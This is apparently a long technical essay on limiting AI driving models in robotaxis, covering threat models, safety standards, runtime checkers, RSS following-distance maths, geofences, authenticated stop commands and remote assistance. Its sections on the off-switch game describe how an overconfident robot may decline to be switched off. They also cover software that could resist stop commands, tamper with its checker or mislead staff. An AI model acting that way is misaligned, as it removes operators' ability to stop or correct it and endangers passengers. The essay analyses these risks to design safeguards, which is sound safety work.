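This design also makes the worst case easier to work out. An intruder who took over one assistant could frighten the passenger by sending the car to the wrong address or making it pull over repeatedly, but could not steer it into a wall. If the intruder took over every assistant in the fleet, they could ask 3,000 cars to pull over at once and cause something like the stoppage in Wuhan. The operator therefore needs to limit how many pull-over requests the fleet will accept in a few minutes, with an exception for real emergencies.

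The short list will sometimes frustrate people. A passenger who wants the car to follow her brother's van will have to give an address instead. This is a fairly small inconvenience, and an operator can add items to the list after testing them.

### What narrowing costs in rare situations

The most serious objection to narrowing a driving model is that the car may understand too little when something strange happens. NVIDIA's results give this some support, since removing written reasoning reduced performance more than twice as much in hard scenes as in ordinary ones. But when Greer and colleagues gave a path planner a vision-language model's general description of each scene, the paths became no more accurate. General knowledge doesn't help a car unless the planner can use it, and a designer can find out whether it does only by measuring.

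The overall average is a poor measure of the loss from narrowing a model. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is rare, and a general model fails seriously in 1 of every million ordinary scenes and in 1% of rare ones. A narrowed version halves the failure rate in ordinary scenes but doubles it in rare ones, to 2%. In a million scenes, the general model fails seriously about 11 times and the narrowed one about 20 times, even though the narrowed one does better in the ordinary scenes that make up 99.9% of the total.

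Engineers should therefore test the two models on the same rare scenes and report those results separately. The models need to drive in simulation, where an early mistake can lead to a later one. NVIDIA likewise no longer considers it sufficient to compare its own models' driving with recorded paths.

They also need a lot of scenes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs roughly

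*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent scenes. For rates of 1% and 2%, that comes to about 2,300. Using the same scenes for both models can reduce the number, but 75 would be far too few, since the expected totals would be less than one failure for one model and one or two for the other.

A test set contains only the kinds of situation that someone thought to include, so it can't directly test how a model will handle situations nobody thought of. A partial solution is to hide whole categories of test scenes, such as those with animals or smoke, from the people removing abilities from the model. The model's results on those scenes give some idea of how it will handle other surprises.

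If the narrowed model does worse, its failures may cluster in a few kinds of scene, and a rule, a better sensor or a call to remote staff may deal with most of them without bringing back the general model. If the model misreads temporary road signs, for example, a small separate sign reader might be enough. Scattered failures with nothing obvious in common are much better evidence that the car needs broad understanding. The designer could then keep the general model but restrict what it can output, or keep the car out of places where it would need that understanding.

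## Writing the limits as testable requirements

A limit on what a driving model can output, or on where the car may go, helps only if a tester can tell whether the car has broken it. The requirement "The taxi must drive safely in good weather and always obey its operator" is too vague to test, because two engineers could watch the same trip in drizzle and disagree about whether the taxi had complied.

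### A specification in four parts

A usable specification covers where the vehicle may drive, what it may do there, what it must never do, and whose instructions it follows. The table gives a sample requirement for each part, using the city robotaxi from earlier. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Sample requirement | Standards that help | What the developer must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
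| Where it may drive | Mapped city streets, up to 50 km/h, in rainfall below 10 mm an hour | ISO 34503 | The limits, and a way for the car to notice that it is about to cross one |
| What it may do | Turn across traffic only if no oncoming driver would have to brake harder than 2 m/s² | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | The amount of risk to accept |
| What it must never do | Write to the channel that carries stop commands | UL 4600, through the safety case | The list of prohibitions |
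| Whose instructions it follows | A passenger may choose the destination but not the manoeuvre | UL 4600, in part | An order of precedence |

The third part is needed because the permissions in the second part limit the car only while its driving software works properly. The prohibitions have to hold even when that software is faulty or an intruder controls it, so engineers need to enforce them by other means and test them separately.

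### What the technical standards contribute

For the first part, developers can use the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which sets out a hierarchy of terms for describing an operational design domain and a format for writing the description. The terms include rainfall, snowfall, lighting, connectivity and temporary road structures. Each statement can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. A developer could replace "no heavy rain" with a statement that excludes rainfall above 10 mm an hour and another that limits speed to 30 km/h when rainfall exceeds 5 mm an hour.

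ISO acknowledges that the standard does not cover how to test these conditions or monitor them on the road. A developer could therefore write an exact domain for a car that can't detect when it has left that domain. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily engineers can overlook this problem. The team, from the chip company Qualcomm, analysed a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software misclassifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they need to steer.

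The team gave this error the lowest rating under ISO 26262, the older standard for electrical and electronic faults, because the driver remains responsible. That rating carries no special safety requirements. But the error can occur without a fault, and when the team analysed it under ISO 21448, which covers harm from systems working as built, they found that it could cause severe injuries and needed further work. The same error would be worse in a driverless taxi, where nobody on board is expected to take the wheel.

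ISO 21448 has developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that hides a lane marking, and sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Developers must also set an acceptance criterion, which states how much remaining risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for setting it, including that the new system should be at least as good as what it replaces. Developers then turn the criterion into validation targets that a test can measure.

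Suppose the criterion allows one injury in 10 million trips from cars wrongly classifying conditions as inside their domain. If one such mistake in 500 injures someone, the target is at most one mistake in 20,000 trips. About 60,000 trips without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the car meets this target. The least reliable number in this calculation is the one in 500. If the true figure is one in 50, the car can meet its target and still injure ten times as many people as allowed.

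ISO/PAS 8800 extends these methods to learned components. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), it requires developers to generate artificial edge cases that expose gaps in the data and the model, but does not specify how to verify the result. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the standard also assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which no one has done for Level 3 systems. The conversion in the example above took one division because there was only one cause of injury, but a real car has thousands of causes that interact.

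UL 4600 brings the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The current edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), published by the standards body Underwriters Laboratories (UL), covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks as well as ordinary driving. It requires a security plan but leaves most security details to others. UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both conform while accepting very different numbers of injuries.

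None of these standards appears to limit what a driving model is able to do. They concern how the vehicle behaves, how developers find its weaknesses, and how they justify their claims. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model itself, but mainly the risk that it isn't capable enough. UL describes its standard as technology neutral, so a company could meet it using either a small planner or a model that can also write software.

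This is sensible, because a standard that capped a model's size or prohibited it from using language could soon be out of date and might rule out a safer car. But it leaves the developer to limit surplus capabilities. UL 4600 provides a place to do so, because its lists of topics are deliberately incomplete and design teams are meant to add their own. A team could add the six dangerous capabilities from its threat model and state how the design prevents each one.

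### Three vague limits, rewritten

Abbaspour and colleagues end their example with a requirement that the system use "diverse sensing procedures" to keep the vehicle inside its domain. This is better than "stay inside the domain", but it doesn't specify how diverse the sensing must be or what should happen when the sensors disagree. The table contains rewritten versions of this requirement and two limits from the threat model.

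| Vague limit | Testable version | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Use diverse sensing to stay inside the domain | Two independent position sources agree to within 5 metres. If they disagree for more than 1 second, or either puts the car outside the boundary, the car begins to end its trip within 10 seconds | Feed one source a false position |
| Do not resist being stopped | After an authenticated stop command, the car begins to stop within 1 second, and drive power is off within 30 seconds. The driving software cannot write to the stop channel or its timer | Send the command while the driving software is frozen, or while it is trying to accelerate. Try to write to the channel from the driving computer |
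| Do not mislead staff | Status reports use fixed fields and match a separate recorder, with speed within 1 km/h and position within 5 metres. Every fault appears within 2 seconds | Create faults and compare the reports with the recorder |

The 30 seconds allowed in the second row are a compromise. At 50 km/h a car can travel about 420 metres in that time, enough to clear a railway crossing or reach the side of the road. But that allowance would not have helped the woman under the Cruise taxi. The specification therefore needs a second command that removes drive power within half a second, wherever the car is, for use when any movement is dangerous. Staff would have to choose between the two commands and will sometimes choose wrongly.

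A car might stop within the time limit in every test and still be able to block the stop command later. The ban on writing to the stop channel addresses this risk, and an engineer can check directly whether the driving software has write permission. The ban is therefore a limit on capability, but it limits only access.

The third requirement is weaker, because a report can be accurate and still leave out what matters. Fixed fields help, since the software doesn't select what to report. They would also have to cover messages to passengers. A screen should display that staff will arrive in five minutes only if dispatch records show that someone is on the way.

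### The Highway Code as a program

Traffic law already covers much of what a car may do on the road, but it is written for human readers. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) translated the UK Highway Code into a program called RoTRA. They analysed all 307 rules by hand and produced 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. They left out rules that don't concern self-driving cars, such as the advice against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility.

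The car sends RoTRA three things:

- a context, either standard driving or an emergency
- its beliefs, such as that the light ahead is red
- its intentions, such as approaching the light

A rule applies if its context matches and the car has sent every belief and intention the rule mentions. RoTRA then returns the actions attached to every applicable rule, labeling each one "must" if the law requires it and "should" if the Code only recommends it. In one timed example, this took about a thousandth of a second on a desktop computer.

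Rule 226 requires drivers to use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, generally when they can't see for more than 100 metres. They may also use fog lights, but must switch them off when visibility improves. Collenette and colleagues split this into two rules. When the car believes visibility is seriously reduced, its headlights must be on and its fog lights should be on. When it believes visibility is clear, its fog lights must be off.

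Even this simple translation changed the rule in two ways. The Code permits fog lights, whereas the program recommends them. The program also replaces the 100-metre threshold with a belief that visibility is "seriously reduced", which the car has to form for itself. A car that set its own threshold at 30 metres could drive through fog without headlights and still follow every instruction. A specification needs to define the beliefs as carefully as the rules, and someone has to test whether the car forms them correctly.

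RoTRA only advises, and the car decides what to do. To see how much the "should" rules matter, Collenette and colleagues built simple simulated cars and gave them three tasks. One car followed all the advice. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" rules and otherwise tried to finish as quickly as possible. Both stopped at red lights, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. (In Britain, a right turn crosses the oncoming lane.) Collenette and colleagues would have failed it on a driving test, although they considered its driving technically legal.

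That last judgement is debatable, because the Code also says that drivers must be considerate. RoTRA returns this instruction too, but the cars had no way to act on it. Collenette and colleagues treated defining consideration as beyond the scope of their paper, and suggested that following the more specific "should" rules could partly stand in for it.

A developer could go a little further by measuring what the car makes other people do. Suppose a turn is considerate if it never forces an oncoming driver to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. An oncoming car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) would travel 67 metres in the five seconds a taxi needs to clear its lane. If the oncoming driver takes one second to react and then brakes at the limit for four, that distance falls by 16 metres, so the taxi may turn only if the other car is at least 51 metres away.

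A tester can check this, but it covers only one kind of consideration. The same taxi could still stop in a cycle lane or edge towards an old man on a crossing to hurry him along. More measures would help with each of these, but there will always be some inconsiderate behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. It would therefore be wise to keep the general instruction in the specification and have people review a sample of trips against it.

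RoTRA also doesn't check whether its rules conflict, and conflicting rules sent Waymo's taxis past school buses. Collenette and colleagues found an implicit order in the Highway Code, in which people directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. Their program does not yet include this order. A developer would have to add it, then search for pairs of rules that require incompatible actions.

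### Whose instructions the car follows

*Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017) divides a car's choices into those settled by law and those left to its owner. The law requires cars to stop at stop signs, so the car only has to comply, while the owner decides whether to pick up a hitchhiker. The paper advises against letting cars learn such things by watching people, since a car that observed other drivers speeding might conclude that it should speed too.

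More people have authority over a robotaxi than over a private car. The table shows a proposed division of that authority, though the law in some places may require a different one.

| Person | May | May not | How to check the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Choose a destination inside the domain; ask to get out | Control the steering or brakes; cancel a stop ordered by the police or operator | A booking code, or a button in the cabin |
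| Remote assistant | Approve or reject a manoeuvre; send a stop command | Steer; raise a speed limit; change software | A personal login that records every action |
| Police officer | Stop the car; direct it past a signal; close a street to it | Change software; take over the fleet | Hand signals for low-risk instructions, confirmation from remote staff for others |
| Operator | Stop one car or all of them; narrow the domain; install approved software | Widen the domain without approval; remove a passenger's way out | Digital signatures from two employees |
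| Regulator | Order the operator to restrict, suspend or recall the fleet | Command a car directly | A formal order to the operator |

The passenger's entries follow UL 4600, which allows for an occupant who requests a destination. The 2022 edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), added a requirement to let an authorised operator or occupant get out safely on demand, without conditions. Because the exit must be safe, a car in the middle lane may first move to a safer place to stop.

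A Streetsblog opinion piece argues that remote assistants need defined powers instead of open-ended ones. It says regulators should know which actions an assistant can authorise, how the company logs them, and how quickly it can withdraw the authority. Speed matters because if an intruder steals an assistant's login, the damage depends on how many cars that login can reach before somebody cancels it.

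Police officers are the hardest to authenticate, because anyone can copy a hand signal or buy a yellow jacket. The car could require more confirmation for riskier instructions. It should stop for anyone who appears to be directing traffic and signals it to stop, since a false signal usually causes only a delay. If the person waves it through a red light or into the oncoming lane, it should wait for remote staff to confirm. This will sometimes hold up a real officer, and Streetsblog reports that NHTSA warned in July of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. A direct telephone line from the police to the remote staff would shorten the wait, as long as the staff answer it.

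In this design, the regulator has no direct link to the cars. A government switch that could halt every company's fleet would be useful in an emergency, but it would also give an intruder one target instead of several.

When instructions conflict, the car should follow a set order of priority instead of defaulting to a stop, because stopping isn't always the cautious choice. A reasonable order would put the police officer first, then the operator, the remote assistant and the passenger. For example, if a passenger asks to get out while an officer is clearing the street for an ambulance, the car should move on and let the passenger out around the corner. None of the four should be able to order the car to move while a person may be underneath it, except through a separate rescue procedure.

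### When a car should obey a stop request

The table assumes that the car will stop when someone with authority tells it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to comply. In the game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it isn't certain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

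Suppose a car has to decide whether to continue a trip. There is a 0.7 probability that continuing is good, worth +10, and a 0.3 probability that something is wrong, which makes continuing worth −20. Stopping is worth 0. The car can't tell which case it is in. Its options have these expected values:

- Continuing regardless is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.
- Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person stops the car only when something is wrong.
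- Deferring to a person who errs half the time is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0.5. When the person errs, the car stops on the good trips and continues on the bad ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result behind the second line. A robot never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

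The person doesn't have to be very reliable. If she errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is more than 1 when *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. But this threshold falls quickly as the car becomes more confident.

| Car's probability that continuing is good | Continuing regardless | Deferring to an unerring person | Highest error rate at which deferring is still worthwhile |
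|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

The last row is the dangerous case if the car is overconfident. Suppose the car puts the probability at 99% when it is really 70%, and the person errs 10% of the time. Deferring would be worth 5.7 and continuing only 1, but the car would calculate that it should continue. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is only partly rational, a robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain.

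Designers could try to give the car the right amount of uncertainty, but too much would make it useless, and nobody can be sure of getting it right for every street. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot with a correct model of people does at least as well by working out what a person wants as by following every order. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more often than it should. A car whose model covers only speed, comfort and crashes might treat a stop request as a mistake when the passenger is frightened of the stranger sharing the taxi. Milli and colleagues conclude that, while such models are imperfect, robots should err on the side of obedience.

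The hardest case for obedience is a child pressing the stop button on a motorway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example, of a car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch". In their model, the car should carry on because it is fairly certain of what it should do and learns almost nothing from the toddler's choice.

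The game also has to change here, because stopping on a motorway isn't worth 0. Say that stopping in a live lane is worth −50, and that leaving at the next exit is worth −1 for the delay. A child who presses the button at random, half the time, gives these results with the original probabilities:

- Continuing regardless is still worth 1.
- Obeying by stopping in the lane is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5.
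- Obeying by leaving at the next exit is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

Most of the harm comes from where the car stops. If it always obeys by leaving at the next exit, it loses 1 point with the child. With an unerring adult, the same rule is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6.7, a gain of 5.7 over continuing. If every passenger were one or the other, the rule would be worthwhile if more than about 15% were unerring adults. The car doesn't need to judge how rational the passenger is. If it ignored people it considered irrational, it might one day ignore an adult who was panicking for a good reason.

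These values are invented, and the game has only one decision and one source of information, whereas a real car can also check its sensors or call someone. Today's driving models also don't generally calculate whether to let people stop them. The game is still a good argument against making obedience depend on the car's own calculation, since that calculation is most likely to be wrong when the car most needs correcting. The time limit for the operator's stop command and the ban on writing to its channel should therefore apply whatever the driving software has concluded.

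The passenger's button can follow a gentler rule. Any press starts a call to a remote assistant, and the car leaves the motorway at the next exit unless the passenger withdraws the request. An adult can register at booking that a child is travelling alone, so that the assistant or a parent decides whether to end the trip. If the call doesn't connect, the car takes the exit anyway and waits somewhere safe with its doors closed, though the child must still be able to open them in a fire.

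## Enforcing the limits while the vehicle drives

Training the driving model to respect these limits isn't enough, so something outside the model has to enforce them. A runtime checker can do this for manoeuvres. It is a separate, simpler component that can veto or replace the model's plan while the vehicle is moving. For other limits, such as where the vehicle may go and who can command it, engineers restrict what the vehicle's computers can access.

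### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the usual arrangement, which engineers call a simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which here is the driving model and aims for comfort and progress as well as safety
- a baseline controller, which does something simple and predictable, such as braking
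- a decision module, which lets the advanced controller drive until the situation is about to become unsafe, then switches to the baseline controller

The decision module and the baseline controller make up the runtime checker. In some designs, the checker can also alter a plan, for example by capping its speed, instead of replacing it.

Hasuo points out that the safety of the whole arrangement then depends only on the two simple parts, at least in the situations their rules cover. This helps a designer who can't show that a large driving model is free of surplus abilities or undesirable behavior, because the model's plans reach the brakes and steering only if the checker approves them. But the model must have no way to change the checker, so the checker should run on its own processor, and the driving software should not be able to write to the checker's memory or adjust its thresholds.

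*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) surveys several kinds of checker, including ones that compare the planned path with the predicted motion of other road users and ones that look for camera images unlike anything in the training data. Its own monitor checks whether a vision-language-action model's path matches the explanation the model wrote for it. A mismatch would be a useful warning, but the path itself still needs checking even when the two match.

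### Deriving a safe following distance

The best-known rules for such a check come from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't assume that others will give way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

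RSS is meant to guarantee that a car never causes a crash, provided other road users behave within stated limits. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one. A car in the middle lane of a motorway can't escape if the cars around it all steer into it, and the only way to rule that out would be to keep it off the road.

For the first rule, imagine one car following another in a single lane. The calculation uses six quantities:

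- *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car.
- *v*₂ is the speed of the front car.
- *ρ* is the response time, the longest the rear car might take to begin braking.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- *b*₁ is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- *b*₂ is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up.

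1. During the response time, the rear car travels *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v*₁ + *aρ*.
2. It then brakes to a stop over a further (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₁).
3. The front car stops after *v*₂²/(2*b*₂).
4. The cars don't touch if the starting gap plus the front car's distance is more than the rear car's distance.

The minimum safe gap, measured from bumper to bumper, is therefore

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

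or zero if this comes out negative. It is enough to compare where the cars stop, because RSS assumes that *b*₁ is smaller than *b*₂. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and might accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.4 metres before braking and 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car travels 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. This is slightly more than the 40 metres a driver would leave under the two-second rule, which Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* describes as an intuitive substitute for the calculation.

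*Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) identifies a mistake in the original paper's derivation. The paper assumed that the rear car travels for the whole response time at the speed it reaches only at the end, which made the gap too long by ½*aρ*². Here the error adds only 38 centimetres, which is on the safe side. The paper's current version has the correct formula, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since proved the rule with theorem-proving software.

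The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The last column of the table shows how many cars per hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 m | 1,500 |
| Response takes 1 second | 63 m | 1,100 |
| Rear car doesn't accelerate during the response | 35 m | 1,800 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m | 2,500 |
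| Rear car may manage only 3 m/s² | 62 m | 1,100 |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,400 |
| Front car might stop instantly | 68 m | 1,000 |
| Wet road halves both cars' braking | 76 m | 900 |

Li and colleagues warn that a safety check can take so long that a correct decision arrives too late. In the formula, if the checker adds a tenth of a second to the response time, the minimum gap grows by nearly 4 metres.

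The rear car can't measure *b*₂ because it has no data on the front car's brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. If the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

Two cars approaching each other in the same lane need a different formula. Both have to stop within the gap, so the minimum gap is the sum of their stopping distances. With the same numbers and both cars braking at 4 m/s², that is about 136 metres. When there are several cars nearby, the checker can calculate separately how each one limits the vehicle's acceleration, then apply the strictest limit. This keeps the program small. Writing the rules takes much longer, because each type of situation needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo expects a complete set to require an enormous effort.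 Until someone writes the missing rules, the driving model has to handle those situations without a guarantee.

### One rejected plan

Suppose a robotaxi is 45 metres behind a van on a fast road, and both are travelling at 20 m/s. The driving model outputs a plan to speed up by 2 m/s over the next second to reach a space in the next lane. At the end of that second, the taxi would be 44 metres behind the van at 22 m/s, a speed that requires a 55-metre gap. The checker caps the planned speed at 20 m/s, so the taxi keeps its place behind the van.

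Then the van brakes at 8 m/s². The driving model has misjudged the van's speed and proposes to carry on.

1. The gap becomes unsafe within about a tenth of a second. The checker rejects the plan and hands control to the baseline controller.
2. Up to half a second later, the taxi begins braking at 4 m/s².
3. The van stops after 25 metres. The taxi is on course to stop after 62 metres, which would leave it about 8 metres behind the van.
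4. When the taxi has slowed to about 8.5 m/s, the gap is safe again. The checker can return control to the driving model, which may finish the stop more gently.

If the taxi had been accelerating at 3 m/s² during the half-second, the final gap would have been almost zero. The rule leaves no margin, so a real design needs some extra distance.

Returning control to the model is good for comfort, but it is risky if the model keeps making the same mistake. Counting rejections would be a sensible addition. After three in ten seconds, for example, the checker could keep control, bring the taxi to a minimal risk condition and alert the operator.

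### Computing everywhere the others could go

Reachability analysis replaces the separate formulas with one general method. The software computes every position and speed that each other road user could have at each moment in the next few seconds, given limits on how fast they can move, turn and brake. It accepts a plan only if the car always avoids the positions others could occupy at that moment and can still reach a safe stop at the end.

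If the van is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it could be 16 to 21.5 metres further along the road after one second, 24 to 46 metres after two, and 25 to 73.5 metres after three. The 25 metres is the van's stopping distance in the RSS calculation. But reachability analysis can also handle bends, junctions and lane changes without a new formula for each.

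The ranges grow quickly, and so does the amount of computing needed. Taken literally, the method would also stop most city traffic. A pedestrian standing 2 metres from the taxi's path, who can move at 2 m/s, could be in front of it within a second. If the taxi took half a second to react and braked at 5 m/s², it would have to stay below about 18 km/h to be sure of either stopping in time or getting past.

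Developers therefore leave out some of what people could do. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) reports that work by Althoff and colleagues excludes behaviour for which the other road user alone would be to blame. With that exclusion, according to the paper, both this method and RSS can guarantee that a car won't cause a collision in the next one or two seconds. The exclusion is easier to defend for drivers than for small children, who do run into the road and wouldn't be blamed for it. Near a school, the taxi should assume that a child might run out, even if that means driving at 18 km/h.

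### Geofences, separate networks and stop commands

A collision checker would not detect that a taxi was driving perfectly to the wrong city, or that a driving model had learned to favour streets with a poor video link. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this weakness by introducing faults into a simulated planner that affected the whole trip, such as entering a restricted region or using up the trip's budget. Two checkers designed to prevent collisions detected none of these faults. A separate monitor that predicted the consequences of the next step raised the share of successful trips from about 44% to 73%. This was a small software benchmark, and more than a quarter of the trips still failed, but it is good evidence that a car needs a separate check on where it is going.

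The simplest version is a geofence, a stored boundary that the vehicle may not cross. The program enforcing it must check the planned path as well as the current position, because a taxi at 50 km/h needs 26 metres to stop and would otherwise already be outside the boundary when the program reacted. In the same benchmark, a monitor that considered only the present state often intervened too late. The boundary also needs a margin at least as large as the error in the car's estimated position.

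Network separation limits who can reach the driving computers. The cabin screen, the passengers' Wi-Fi and the cellular modem should be on a different network from the steering and brakes. A small gateway between the networks should pass only a fixed list of messages and discard everything else, including any message from the driving model to an outside address. This slows remote diagnosis, because engineers can't log in directly to a malfunctioning car. Software updates also need their own carefully guarded route. Some companies separate the wireless link as well. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026, and Zoox's reply describes a private wireless network that only authorised devices can join.

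A stop command needs authentication because a false one can block a road. A digital signature shows that the command came from the operator, but an intruder could record a genuine command and send it again the next day, so each command also needs a vehicle number, a serial number and an expiry time. The receiver should act on the brakes and motor directly, without passing the command through the driving model. A car whose clock is wrong might reject a genuine command as expired, so it would be reasonable to accept a slightly late command to stop one car, but never one to stop a whole fleet.

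A stop command can't reach a car that has lost its signal. Engineers can work around this by having the operator regularly send a "carry on" message and programming the car to end its trip if the messages stop. But then a network failure would stop every car at once, perhaps much as happened in Wuhan. Giving each car several minutes to find a parking place would reduce the disruption, but it would also let a compromised car keep driving for that long.

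### Advice without steering

Remote assistants also need limits on what they can command. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's driverless trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither staff nor outsiders can drive them remotely. This limit is stronger than a company rule against remote driving, because someone with a stolen password can't override it. The companies' replies show that they set different limits on remote assistants.

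| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres, or approve ones the vehicle proposes |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a special team can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Change the path, restart systems, and as a last resort drive the car at up to 10 mph |

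Waymo's reply is the most detailed. The car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, keeps driving while it waits, and can reject the answer. Waymo wrote that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. About 70 assistants are on duty for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, although not all the cars are on the road at once. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad, and a complete answer takes seconds. Each assistant's account gives access only to the tools that person has qualified to use, and Waymo logs every interaction. As of February, nobody had used the 2 mph tool outside training.

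Waymo withheld its procedures for a failed connection and the number of requests for remote help per mile, calling both confidential business information. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, none of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much the cars rely on human judgement, or how many would need help at once in another blackout.

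The senator's office also criticised Waymo for the longer delay to its overseas staff. The delay matters less for advice than it would for steering, since a tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds a person takes to read a scene. More seriously, the office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave it incorrect information, although every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Advice that the car acts on can affect its driving almost as much as direct steering. The runtime checker should therefore apply the same rules to every plan, whoever suggested it, and no assistant's answer should be able to override the rule about school buses.

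Tesla's arrangement is harder to judge. Remote driving lets staff clear a stranded car from a junction without waiting for someone to arrive, which would have helped in the San Francisco blackout. Tesla requires the car to be at or below 2 mph before anyone can take over, and the car enforces the 10 mph limit. But an intruder who got past those protections could steer the car, and even at 10 mph it can injure a pedestrian. Waymo's 2 mph tool seems a better compromise because it allows only short movements at fixed steering angles.

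### If the checker can't detect the danger either

A checker that relies on the driving model's own list of objects inherits any mistakes in that list. If a stopped lorry is missing from it, the checker treats the road as empty and approves a path into the lorry. The proof that the following distance is safe doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the positions and speeds are correct.

Engineers can allow for small errors by widening the limits. If the checker might be wrong by 2 metres about the gap and 1 m/s about the van's speed, the minimum gap rises from 43 to about 48 metres. To catch objects the main software misses, the checker needs its own sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. The second can be much simpler, since it only has to find something solid in the way and measure the distance. When a Cruise taxi ran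 into the back of a bus, its main software had rejected correct lidar data, and a checker that used the lidar separately might have braked.

The benefit depends on how independent the subsystems are. Suppose each misses a serious hazard once in 30,000 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same hazard about once in a billion hours. If just 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as thick spray, both fail about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times as often. Using different types of sensor helps, but heavy weather can affect several types at once, and the same engineers may have made the same assumption in both programs.

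A second subsystem also adds false alarms. If either one can trigger the brakes, the car brakes for phantom objects about twice as often and may be hit from behind. Requiring both to detect an obstacle would prevent most phantom braking, but the car wouldn't brake for a hazard that only one detected. It seems better to brake gently when one subsystem detects an obstacle and hard when both do. But both may miss the space under the car, where the Cruise taxi lost track of the woman it had hit.

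### If the limits hold up traffic

From the start, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules that would not make a car so defensive that it blocks the road. The table of following distances shows that a lane loses a third of its capacity if each car assumes the one in front might stop instantly.

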